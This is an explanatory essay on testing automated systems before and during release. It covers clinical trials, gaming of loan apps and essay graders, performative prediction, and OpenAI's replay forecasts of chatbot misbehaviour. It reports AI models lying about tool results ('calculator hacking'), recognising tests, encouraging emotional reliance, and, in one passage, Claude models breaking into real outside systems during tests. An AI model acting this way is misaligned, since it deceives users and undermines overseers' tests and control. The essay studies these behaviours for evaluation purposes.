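Clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes, and their recorded diagnoses and treatment plans were more often appropriate. The trial found no improvement in the use of antibiotics or in the treatment of high blood pressure. The typical visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the alerts did not add much to its length.

*AI as an intervention* suggests that silent trials measure an early result that tends to go with the outcome that matters. In the Kenyan trial, better notes did not lead to a clear fall in treatment failures, which shows how uncertain that link can be. One reason is that about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool, so even excellent advice could help only a few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, a trial would need about 146,000 patients, before allowing for similarities among patients of the same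 clinician. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting a modest benefit in such clinics would take more than 100,000.

The San Diego results allow only a partial comparison between silent and live use. Shashikumar and colleagues report that in-hospital sepsis deaths were 17% lower after COMPOSER went live, but that result did not come from a randomized trial, so other changes in care may explain some of the drop. It also comes from the older version of the system, while the silent trial tested the one with the language model.

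## Loan scores and essay grades: people who adapt once the system counts

Loan applicants and students have good reason to adapt their behavior to get better scores from an automated system, whereas patients don't adjust their blood pressure to get a better score from a hospital's sepsis model. A shadow trial can't show how applicants and students would adapt, because nobody gains by adapting to a decision that has no effect.

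A field experiment in Kenya measured an effect that a shadow-mode trial would miss. A standard scoring rule looked slightly better than one built to allow for gaming when the scores had no consequences, but it did clearly worse once money was at stake and people could see the formula.

### Paying people to look rich to an app

Many Kenyans borrow through phone apps that judge applicants partly by how they use their phones. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) imitated these lenders with an app that 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi installed. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they instead paid weekly rewards similar in size to a typical digital loan of about $5.

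In some weeks the reward did not depend on phone use, and the app recorded people's normal behavior. These control weeks resemble a shadow trial, since the researchers could calculate what any rule would have paid. In other weeks the app made random offers, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, which showed how easily people could change each behavior. In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income or some other trait. Some of them, chosen at random, also saw the formula.

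The simple offers changed some behaviors much more than others. For each extra cent offered per text, people sent about 25 more texts a week. An extra cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only about 0.5. The figure for texts is imprecise, though the offers' combined effect on the behaviors they rewarded was statistically clear. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behavior about twice as easily as people at the 10th. These differences make gaming harmful, because a lender could correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount if everyone did it equally.

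The standard formula for income rewarded outgoing calls and penalized outgoing texts. People who saw this formula made about 14 more calls a week and sent about 17 fewer texts than in control weeks, though neither change was statistically significant. People who did not see it tended to change their behavior in ways it penalized. Across all the traits, 75% of the estimated changes were in the direction the formula rewarded when people could see it, compared with 39% when they could not.

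The researchers used the random offers to build a second rule, which gave less weight to behaviors that people could fake easily. For income, the new rule cut the penalty on outgoing texts by about three-quarters but kept most of the reward for calls. The table shows how far each rule's payments typically were from what people's true traits should have earned them, averaged over all the traits.

| Situation | Typical error, standard rule | Typical error, rule that allows for gaming |
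|---|---|---|
| Control weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule in force, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule in force, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Someone choosing between the rules using only the control weeks would have picked the standard rule. But when the formula was shown, the standard rule's error was 51 cents larger than the other rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The errors were too close to tell which rule was better when the formula was hidden.

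That last result is only mildly reassuring for lenders who keep their formulas secret. Each challenge lasted less than a week, so participants had little time to work out a hidden formula or hear about it from friends, while borrowers have years. The experiment may also overstate the usual benefit of allowing for gaming, because the researchers favored traits for which the two methods produced noticeably different rules, as they explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

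### Essay graders that rewarded nonsense

According to Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, supporters of automated essay scoring first justified it by how closely its scores matched those of human graders. One of the main products is e-rater, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for graduate school applicants. ETS built e-rater by finding the combination of measurable features, such as long words, rare words and the number of paragraphs, that best reproduced human scores on a large collection of student essays.

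These features tend to go with good writing when students write for human readers. But as with a bank's risk model, an agreement rate is evidence of accuracy only for the kind of cases it was measured on, and essays written to get a high score from a machine are a different kind.

ETS tested early on whether people could fool e-rater, its essay-scoring program. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited experts in writing, linguistics and software to submit essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. According to NCTE, an association of English teachers, human readers were within one point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater was within one point of them only 65% of the time. NCTE also reports that getting an undeservedly high score was easier than getting an undeservedly low one, and that some essays earned the top score of 6 by repeating whole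 paragraphs. The 65% applies only to essays written to fool e-rater, but it shows how much the program's agreement with human readers depended on who was writing and why. According to Powers and colleagues (2014), ETS later added a check that sends repetitive essays straight to human readers.

In 2014, Les Perelman of MIT and three students wrote BABEL, a program that turns up to three keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long words, and submitted its essays to ETS's online practice test for the GRE. A typical sentence reads, "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, reports that 16 of 38 essays received a 6. Fourteen of those were between 950 and 999 words long.

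ETS responded with a detector, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). In tests, it identified every BABEL essay and flagged only 76 of 434,656 real exam responses, all of which human graders had already given the lowest score or none. Perelman objects that the detector solves a nonexistent problem, because no student could take the program into an exam. Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to write such gibberish, and they also started work on a more general measure of whether an essay's words belong together. E-rater's scoring had improved only somewhat. Without the flag, a 2016 version still gave BABEL essays 3s and 4s on two graduate-school tasks, and almost all 5s on one test of English as a foreign language.

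The gaming that real students do is harder to measure. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human readers did. They suggested that coaching schools might be one reason, because students there memorize well-written passages that are only loosely on topic. Another possible reason is that e-rater misses many errors with "a" and "the". Some tricks have little effect. When another ETS team replaced up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms, 80% to 90% of the scores stayed the same.

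Graders built on current language models should easily recognize BABEL's nonsense. But coaches would then look for whatever the new grader overrates, and a high match with human scores on old essays can't reveal what that is. A safer design limits what anyone can gain by fooling the machine. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe one such design, in which e-rater only checks one human reader's score. If the two scores differ too much, a second person reads the essay, and the student gets the average of the two human scores.

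### Fraudsters who learn from every answer

Professional fraudsters have more time and motivation than students to study the system. Björkegren and colleagues recount a case that Bloomberg reported in 2015, in which a fraudster watched a digital lender's loan decisions for several months and worked out how its algorithm made them. He then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

The fraudster learned what he needed from the lender's decisions. A model in shadow mode doesn't approve or reject anyone, so outsiders can't learn from it, and its record shows no exploitation even if the model would be easy to exploit.

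Filters for spam and payment fraud have the same weakness. In an invented example, a payment company runs a new filter in shadow mode during a month with 1,000 fraudulent payments. Of these, 900 use a method that the filter recognizes 95% of the time, and 100 use one that it recognizes 20% of the time. The filter would have caught 855 + 20 = 875 of them, or 87.5%. After launch, criminals switch methods when their payments keep failing, until 300 of 1,000 fraudulent payments use the first method and 700 use the second. The unchanged filter now catches 285 + 140 = 425, or 42.5%.

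The company would have been better prepared if it had looked at the 20% as well as the 87.5%. The filter may still be worth having, because the second method might cost criminals more or earn them less, and some may give up.

### Stable models and optimal models

Companies usually try to stop people from adapting to the system by keeping the formula secret and retraining the model on recent data. Whether this works depends on how strongly people react to it, and researchers have analyzed the question mathematically.

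*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury chooses a rule for classifying people. Contestant knows something about the rule and can spend money or effort to change his features before Jury classifies him. Jury wants to classify him by his original features, so it should choose the rule that will be most accurate after he responds.

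*Performative Prediction* treats the problem more generally and distinguishes two kinds of model:

- A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the cases that it brings about itself. A developer who retrains it on those cases gets the same model back.
- An optimal model has the lowest error when we judge every model on the cases that it would bring about.

Suppose a lender wants to estimate income from the number of calls people make. We measure both as differences from the average, in units that give each a variance of 1, and assume that income exactly equals calls before anyone adapts. The lender's rule multiplies calls by a weight, w. Each person responds by making g × w extra calls, where g is how easily that person can game the rule. Gaming ability is unrelated to income and has a variance of v. If the lender corrects for the average amount of gaming, its average squared error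 once the rule is in force is:

error = (1 − w)² + v × w⁴

The first part comes from ignoring some of the real differences in income, and the second from mistaking gaming for income. If the lender then retrains, the weight that best fits people's new behavior is:

next w = 1 ÷ (1 + v × w²)

The table shows four possible weights when v is 2.

| Rule | Weight | Error in a shadow trial | Error once in force |
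|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to shadow data | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Stable | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Optimal | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Same estimate for everyone | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Once applicants adapt, the rule that was perfect in the shadow trial does worse than a rule that ignores calls. The optimal rule performs only moderately well in the trial. If the lender retrained it, the formula would raise the weight on calls from 0.50 to 0.67, and the rule would no longer be optimal.

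Starting from a weight of 1, retraining gives 0.33, 0.82, 0.43 and 0.73, and gradually settles at 0.59. If people differ more in their ability to game, so that v is 10, the weight never settles and ends up alternating between about 0.89 and about 0.11, because people respond to each new rule by abandoning the behavior that would have justified it. In this example, the change from settling to alternating happens at v = 4.

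*Performative Prediction* gives a similar, general limit on how strongly people can react. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to settle on a single stable model if ε < γ ÷ β. Here ε is how far the cases shift when the model changes, γ is how sharply the error curves upward around the best model, and β is how quickly the slope of the error can change as the model or the data change. The stable model can then be close to the optimal one, but the two may differ.

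Newer work needs weaker assumptions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods becomes stable however people react, provided the developer finally chooses at random among all the models used along the way. This can take many deployments, according to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), which looks for ways to reduce the number. A lender that waits a year for each set of repayments can make only a few deployments in a practical amount of time.

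Retraining can also produce a rule that looks accurate on its training data but fails once people respond to it. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the retrained rule was still switching between two very different versions after 1,000 rounds. In every round they report, its average squared error was below 2 on the training data and above 1,000 once people had responded. A rule that anticipated gaming had an error of about 7.

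Finding the best such rule can take an impractical amount of computing. Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for some kinds of gaming costs, including those that Björkegren and colleagues assumed. For the general problem, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that there is probably no fast way to find even a rule that no small change would improve.

### When adapting is an improvement

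Institutions want some of the behavior that these models treat as gaming. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an early version of the Kenya study, gives the example of students who study because there is an exam. In Hardt and colleagues' game, Jury tries to judge Contestant's original features, so a student who learned the material after hearing about the test would count as having cheated.

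Lenders often can't tell from a score whether someone has become a safer borrower or only looks like one. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named getting a bigger digital loan among their top five reasons for saving in their mobile accounts. Someone who has built up real savings is probably a safer borrower, but someone who raised the balance by borrowing from a cousin for a week is not.

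Repayments can show whether applicants who raised their scores became more reliable borrowers. Suppose 12% of borrowers with low scores default and 5% of those with high scores do, and a group of applicants moves from low to high after the new model launches. If about 5% of the group default, they have improved, but if about 12% do, they have only learned what the model rewards. A shadow trial can't supply this evidence because applicants don't adapt to the model until its scores affect decisions.

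Gaming can even improve predictions. If the people who find it easiest to change a behavior are also the borrowers the lender wants, a change in that behavior is a useful signal, and the rule should give it more weight.

### Measuring adaptation before launch

The Kenya experiment is an incentivized pilot, in which people receive real money according to the new rule before the organization relies on it. The random offers let the researchers predict how each rule would perform once people could see the formula. For the rule that accounted for gaming, they predicted a typical error of $4.02, and the actual error was $4.13. For the standard rule, they predicted $7.78, and the actual error was $4.64. The researchers therefore identified the better rule but greatly overestimated how much gaming would reduce the standard rule's accuracy.

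Asking people to guess how others would adapt is cheaper than running an experiment but less reliable. The researchers also asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to guess how much Kenyans would change each behavior for money. The costs of changing behavior implied by these guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with those measured in the experiment.

A red team is a group that an organization asks to attack its own system, as ETS did in 2001. It can find a serious weakness in days, but it can't tell the organization how many real users will find it. For example, BABEL showed that e-rater would give a 6 to complete nonsense, which no student has ever needed to write. A red team also needs to see the system's answers, so it should work with the candidate system directly instead of waiting for shadow logs to accumulate.

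Staged release gives real users a reason to adapt while limiting the harm. A lender would learn more about how applicants adapt by switching one whole town to the new system for a year than by switching a small random share of applicants everywhere. An exam board could use a new grader for every student in one region and have people reread a random sample of the essays. If the machine's scores rise but the human scores don't, students have learned to get higher machine scores without writing better essays.

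Even a small release may not reveal what professional fraudsters will do, since someone who finds a weakness during it can wait to exploit it until there is more to steal. The fraudster who studied the Kenyan-style lending app waited months before using what he had learned. A daily cap on the lender's total payouts would have protected it better than another month of testing.

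## Language models and AI agents: replaying real use before release

In a new chatbot's first weeks, most people ask it for much the same things as they asked the previous one, though they do adapt to it. A developer can therefore take recent conversations with the current model, have an unreleased model write the next reply, and count how often the unreleased model misbehaves.

OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and it has compared its forecasts with what its models did after release. The forecasts were usually right about whether a behavior would become much more or less common, but some of the predicted rates were far off. AI agents are harder to test this way because each action changes what the agent sees next, and a stored record contains only the results of another model's actions.

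### From a stored conversation to a forecast

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test a new model on past conversations with the current one. Suppose a user gets help with a spreadsheet from a chatbot, then asks it to look up an exchange rate. The method keeps the conversation through that request and deletes the current model's answer and everything after it. The new model then writes its own reply, which the user never sees. Another language model grades that reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing hateful content or lying about what a tool returned.

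This is strictly a backtest, because the inputs are stored. But they are recent and randomly sampled from real requests, whereas most safety tests use prompts that someone wrote or chose because they were difficult. An automated audit also searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior not yet on the list. After release, the researchers apply the same grading instructions to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

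The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business customers and any conversation with an attached file, so the results may not hold for those kinds of use.

The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies.

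| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. OpenAI would have expected about one case in 59,000 replies, but there was one in 2,800, or 21 times the expected rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a much smaller median error, a factor of 1.5, which would mean forecasting either 15 or 6.7 cases when the true number is 10.

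### Predicting changes

Knowing whether a behavior will become more or less common may be enough to make a release decision. Williams and colleagues found that the replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next.

OpenAI's older test uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and the researchers could compare it with the replays on nine of the 20 behaviors. For those nine, the replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes (92%), and the older test predicted 7 (54%). Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it had recorded no failures by any of the models and so could not predict a change. The replays had a smaller lead when smaller changes were included, with 20 of 27 correct compared with 16 for the older test.

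*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared predictions of how much people would use a chatbot with the results of live experiments. The predictions agreed best with the results when the two models belonged to different capability tiers, and agreement was more modest when they belonged to the same tier.

The replays did not beat the simplest possible forecast, which is that nothing will change. Before looking at the data on GPT-5.4's real use, Williams and colleagues had publicly registered a prediction that they would, along with the measure they would use. If graders find K cases of a behavior in N real replies, a forecast rate of p receives this penalty:

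penalty = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

The penalty is lowest when p equals the actual rate, K ÷ N. The same proportional error raises the penalty more when the behavior is common. For example, forecasting half the true rate raises the penalty about ten times as much for a behavior that is ten times as frequent.

The replays had a lower penalty than the no-change guess for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but their average penalty was slightly higher. Most of that difference came from three behaviors. The replays did much better than the guess on lying about tools, worse by about as much on invented facts, and worse again on calculator hacking. Chance could easily produce a difference this small, so the result does not show that either method is better.

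The replays had a smaller error than the no-change guess for 8 of the 11 behaviors that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. They are most useful for behaviors that change more, but a developer doesn't know in advance which ones those will be.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, but some of the work was done after its release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the replay software after the model came out, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found two mistakes in the figures for the rival forecasts, and correcting them made the replays compare less favorably. With the corrected figures, the replays still beat the older test's estimates for 6 of 9 behaviors. Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmation, because they made the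 corrections after seeing the outcomes.

The search for new kinds of misbehavior has had few real tests. The researchers knew of only one significant new kind in ChatGPT over the whole period, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Their audit found it in simulated GPT-5.1 replies, but they ran the audit after the model's release, and the behavior was fairly common.

### Where the errors came from

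A forecast can go wrong because the old model's conversations differ from the ones the new model will have, or because the replay software does not reproduce the conditions of real use. After release, the researchers could separate these by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations:

forecast ÷ actual rate = (replay on old conversations ÷ replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations ÷ actual rate)

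The first factor measures the effect of using old conversations, and the second measures the effect of the replay environment. In an invented example, a behavior occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies in real use, 10 times when the new model replays its own conversations, and 12 times when it replays the old model's. The first factor is 12/10, or 1.2, and the second is 10/30, or about 0.33. Multiplying them shows that the forecast is 0.4 times the actual rate. The two errors partly cancel because the old conversations raise the forecast slightly while the replay environment lowers it much more.

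Most of the largest errors came from the replay environment. With a perfect one, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve real users. They have since fixed this, which should help, but only forecasts for later models can show how much.

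Using old conversations skewed the results surprisingly little, probably because successive GPT-5 models were similar enough that people used them in similar ways. A model with a major new ability would attract requests that the stored conversations do not contain. The rate of a typical misbehavior also varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations instead of sampling from a longer period.

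The comparison with real use also depends on the grader. If the grader misses a subtle kind of deception in the replays, it will miss it after release too, and the forecast will still look accurate. Similarly, a payroll parallel run won't reveal an error that both systems share. Some of the grading also relies on the model's written reasoning, and future models may write down less of it.

### One reply at a time, and failures too rare to appear

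Each replay ends after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded, and the earlier replies in the conversation still come from the old model. If a new model encourages users to depend on it a little more with every message, a replay measures only the increase from one reply. With GPT-5.4, replies that encouraged emotional reliance were three times as common as forecast, though the replay environment may explain much of the difference. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

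The number of replays also limits which failures they can detect. OpenAI does not expect these replays to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, but it would happen about ten times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. As in the tests of self-driving cars, a clean record only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Developers could replay risky conversations more often than they occur in real use and then adjust the estimated failure rate to correct for this, but they still wouldn't find failures that arise only in situations missing from the old conversations.

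### Can models tell a replay from real use?

A language model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. To find out how recognizable different tests are, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts and classify each as a test or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays.

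Standard tests are often recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 labeled as tests, people were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The researchers also checked the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while producing its replies. In tests for deception and cheating, 62% to 76% of transcripts contained reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading the model, compared with 0.12% in real conversations. The replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real conversations on every measure.

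This is good evidence that replays look like real use to GPT-5.2, but a more capable model might detect differences that GPT-5.2 missed. A model might also recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Outside researchers can't get private ChatGPT conversations, so the team tried the method on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75 times to 2.44 times. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that the public conversations worked much less well for behavior involving tools and long tasks. Errors for six such categories, including calculator hacking, were about 37 times as large as for the others. People in 2023 were mostly chatting, so their conversations contain few situations where an agent can go wrong.

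### When an agent leaves the recorded path

Suppose a shop's current AI agent handles a complaint about a missing parcel. It looks up the order, finds that the courier has lost the parcel, and issues a refund. A candidate agent receives the same complaint in shadow mode but tries to email the courier first. The shop's software blocks the email, so the courier doesn't reply, and the log contains no reply to use instead because the current agent never wrote to the courier.

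Two agents doing the same task soon take different paths. If they have a 95% chance of choosing the same action at each step, regardless of earlier steps, they will still be on the same path in about 60% of cases after 10 steps, but in only about 8% after 50.

The evaluator can stop the comparison when the candidate first chooses a different action from the current agent, but then the trial mostly tests the opening steps. The evaluator can instead show the candidate the current agent's recorded history at every step and ask only for the next action. This is an open-loop test like those for self-driving cars, so it can't show how the candidate's own errors would build up or whether it would recover from them.

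Replaying decisions one by one works better when each decision depends little on the others. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a company that wanted to replace a large model with a smaller one trained on the large model's decisions. The company replayed recorded decisions to the small model and measured how often it chose the same action. It then compared that rate with how often the large model repeated its own choice when given the same case again, much as Twitter's Diffy compared two copies of the old code. If the large model repeats its choice only 90% of the time, a small model that matches it 88% of the time is nearly as close as it can reasonably get. Because the large model's choices could be wrong, the company also had people compare the models' decisions without knowing which model had made them.

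### Simulating the tools

The remaining option is to invent the missing reply. OpenAI tried this with about 120,000 sessions in which its own employees had used a coding agent. A session can involve hundreds of actions, including opening files, running programs and contacting other services. An unreleased model that carried these out for real could cause the harm the test is meant to detect, such as leaking secrets or damaging systems.

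A second language model therefore wrote the replies that the tools might have returned. Williams and colleagues gave this simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that it could repeat the recorded result when the new agent took the same action;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run many of the agent's commands for real;
- a database of past actions and the replies they had produced;
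- read-only access to network services.

Read-only access stops the simulator from changing data, though Meta's experience with replayed traffic shows that even such requests can disturb a shared service.

To test the simulator, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 two versions of the last part of a session, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

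A simulated reply can look real and still be wrong. If the agent changes some code and the simulator reports that all tests passed, the real tests might have failed and led the agent to act differently. The researchers therefore also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, and the rates of misbehavior were close to those in the real sessions. This is better evidence than the guessing game, but it is an easy case. A model replaying its own sessions tends to take similar actions, so the simulator can often reuse the recorded results. When a new model takes a different approach, the simulator has to invent more of them.

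The replays for the next model, GPT-5.5, indicated that it would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues do not report how that forecast compared with GPT-5.5's later behavior, so the agent version of the method, unlike the chat version, has not yet been checked this way.

In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents during cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. The models tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real.

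### Agents that propose and people who approve

A company can avoid simulation by letting the agent propose each action and having an employee carry it out or reject it. The agent then works from real responses, such as a courier's reply to an approved email. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends either this design or shadow mode for agents that can change records or start other processes. It considers a small canary release sufficient for an agent that only reads and summarizes. The April 2026 guidance for US banks does not help them make this choice because it excludes AI agents.

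Having a person approve an agent's proposals resembles the active shadow mode of air traffic control, because approved proposals take effect. It tests the agent and the person together. The person will often stop a bad action before it leads to others, so the agent may do much better with approval than it would alone.

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed and surveyed developers of agents already in use, and found that close supervision was the norm. They report that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that 74% of the developers relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

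### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic is running one of the few company trials with public results. Its AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs in Utah. The pilot began in January 2026, and in its first phase a doctor must approve every renewal.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months.

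| The system's proposal | Share of cases | Doctors who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription | 72% | 91% |
| Refer the case to a doctor | 28% | 69% |

The overall agreement rate works out to about 85%. Before the pilot, Doctronic had cited a 99.2% match with clinicians' decisions (Fortune, 2026). Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) traces a 99% figure to an earlier company study of treatment plans for urgent-care patients seen remotely. Renewing a blood-pressure drug for someone who already takes it is a different task, so the older figure was weak evidence of how well the system would handle renewals.

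When doctors disagreed with a referral, they thought the system was too cautious, an error that delays the patient but is unlikely to cause harm. Disagreements over proposed renewals matter more. In the other 9% of proposed renewals, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed the case and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

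That standard is generous, because if two doctors would each independently approve 80% of a set of doubtful renewals, 96% would get at least one approval. The doctors also judged the renewals from information the system had gathered, so they might not have known about a symptom it never asked about. And they were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review.

The pilot cannot yet show how the system performs alone. The plan is to review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, then let the system act alone while doctors check a 10% sample. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Even if 250 renewals contain no serious errors, the true error rate could still be 1.2%, by the rule from the section on self-driving cars. Once doctors check only the 10% sample, if one renewal in 1,000 is unsafe, the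 system will issue about 10,000 renewals on average before the sample includes an unsafe one.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits, because the state had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases. In April the state's medical licensing board called for an immediate suspension, partly because a prescription renewal lets a doctor notice side effects and adjust the dose. An agreement rate on renewals does not measure what patients lose without that check.

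### What happens when people stop checking

*Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system that audits waybills, the documents that accompany shipments. The system suggests an answer for each one, but human auditors still review them all as part of their normal work, so the company learns the right answers at no extra cost. The system was right about 77% to 80% of the time on three sets of cases. Its developers call it an agent, but in everyday use it follows fixed rules and never calls a language model. When they let a language model handle the 13% to 20% of cases that the rules could not decide, accuracy fell.

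As accuracy improves, the company plans to skip human review for cases in which the system is confident. The company will then no longer learn the right answers for those cases, much as courts never learn how jailed defendants would have behaved. If the system is confidently wrong about a new type of shipment, nobody will notice unless auditors keep checking a random sample of the confident cases. The auditors' answers are also less independent than they look, because auditors who have seen the system's suggestion may accept it without checking carefully.

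Companies appear to be getting more cautious about removing human review of AI agents' changes. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of organizations that use autonomous agents. The share that let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Of respondents whose organizations test AI before release, 61% had seen an agent or other language-model feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers in the past year. The respondents were 140 self-selected readers and panel members, and one failure was enough to count, so the survey doesn't show how often tested agents fail.

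### An agent and its human rivals on the same question

An evaluator can also let an agent work through a whole project in a separate environment, instead of comparing individual actions. The agent's actions then have real results, so nobody has to simulate them, and the agent can take a completely different route from the people doing the same job. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call their version a "shadow evaluation".

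An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central question of each of two AI research papers that were not yet public, so it could not find the answers online or remember them from training. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The agent had six days, $3,000 in language model credits, further credits for computing, and web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

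They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Its early ideas resembled the human authors' ideas, but it dropped them after small, weak tests. In the persona project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. It ended both projects with more than half of its language-model budget unspent.

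Comparing the agent's actions with the human authors' would have missed much of this, because the agent started in a similar direction and most of its individual steps were competent. Reading the logs helped explain the poor result. The agent repeatedly asked for automated reviews of its drafts, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. It responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

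Logs can also reveal problems even when the result is good. *CARE* (2026) describes a testing process for customer-service agents that checks every decision in a simulated conversation as well as the outcome. For instance, an agent might issue the correct refund without verifying the customer's identity. Agents that pass then handle part of the live traffic, and the company compares their customers' satisfaction with that of customers served by the current agent over the same period.

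Shadow evaluations are slow and expensive because experts must spend days on each review. They also don't suit work that depends on other people's responses, because a separate environment contains no real customers or couriers. The evidence is thin because it covers only two papers. The graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach, and the agent knew it was being evaluated. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and two other Claude models, Opus 5 and Fable 5.
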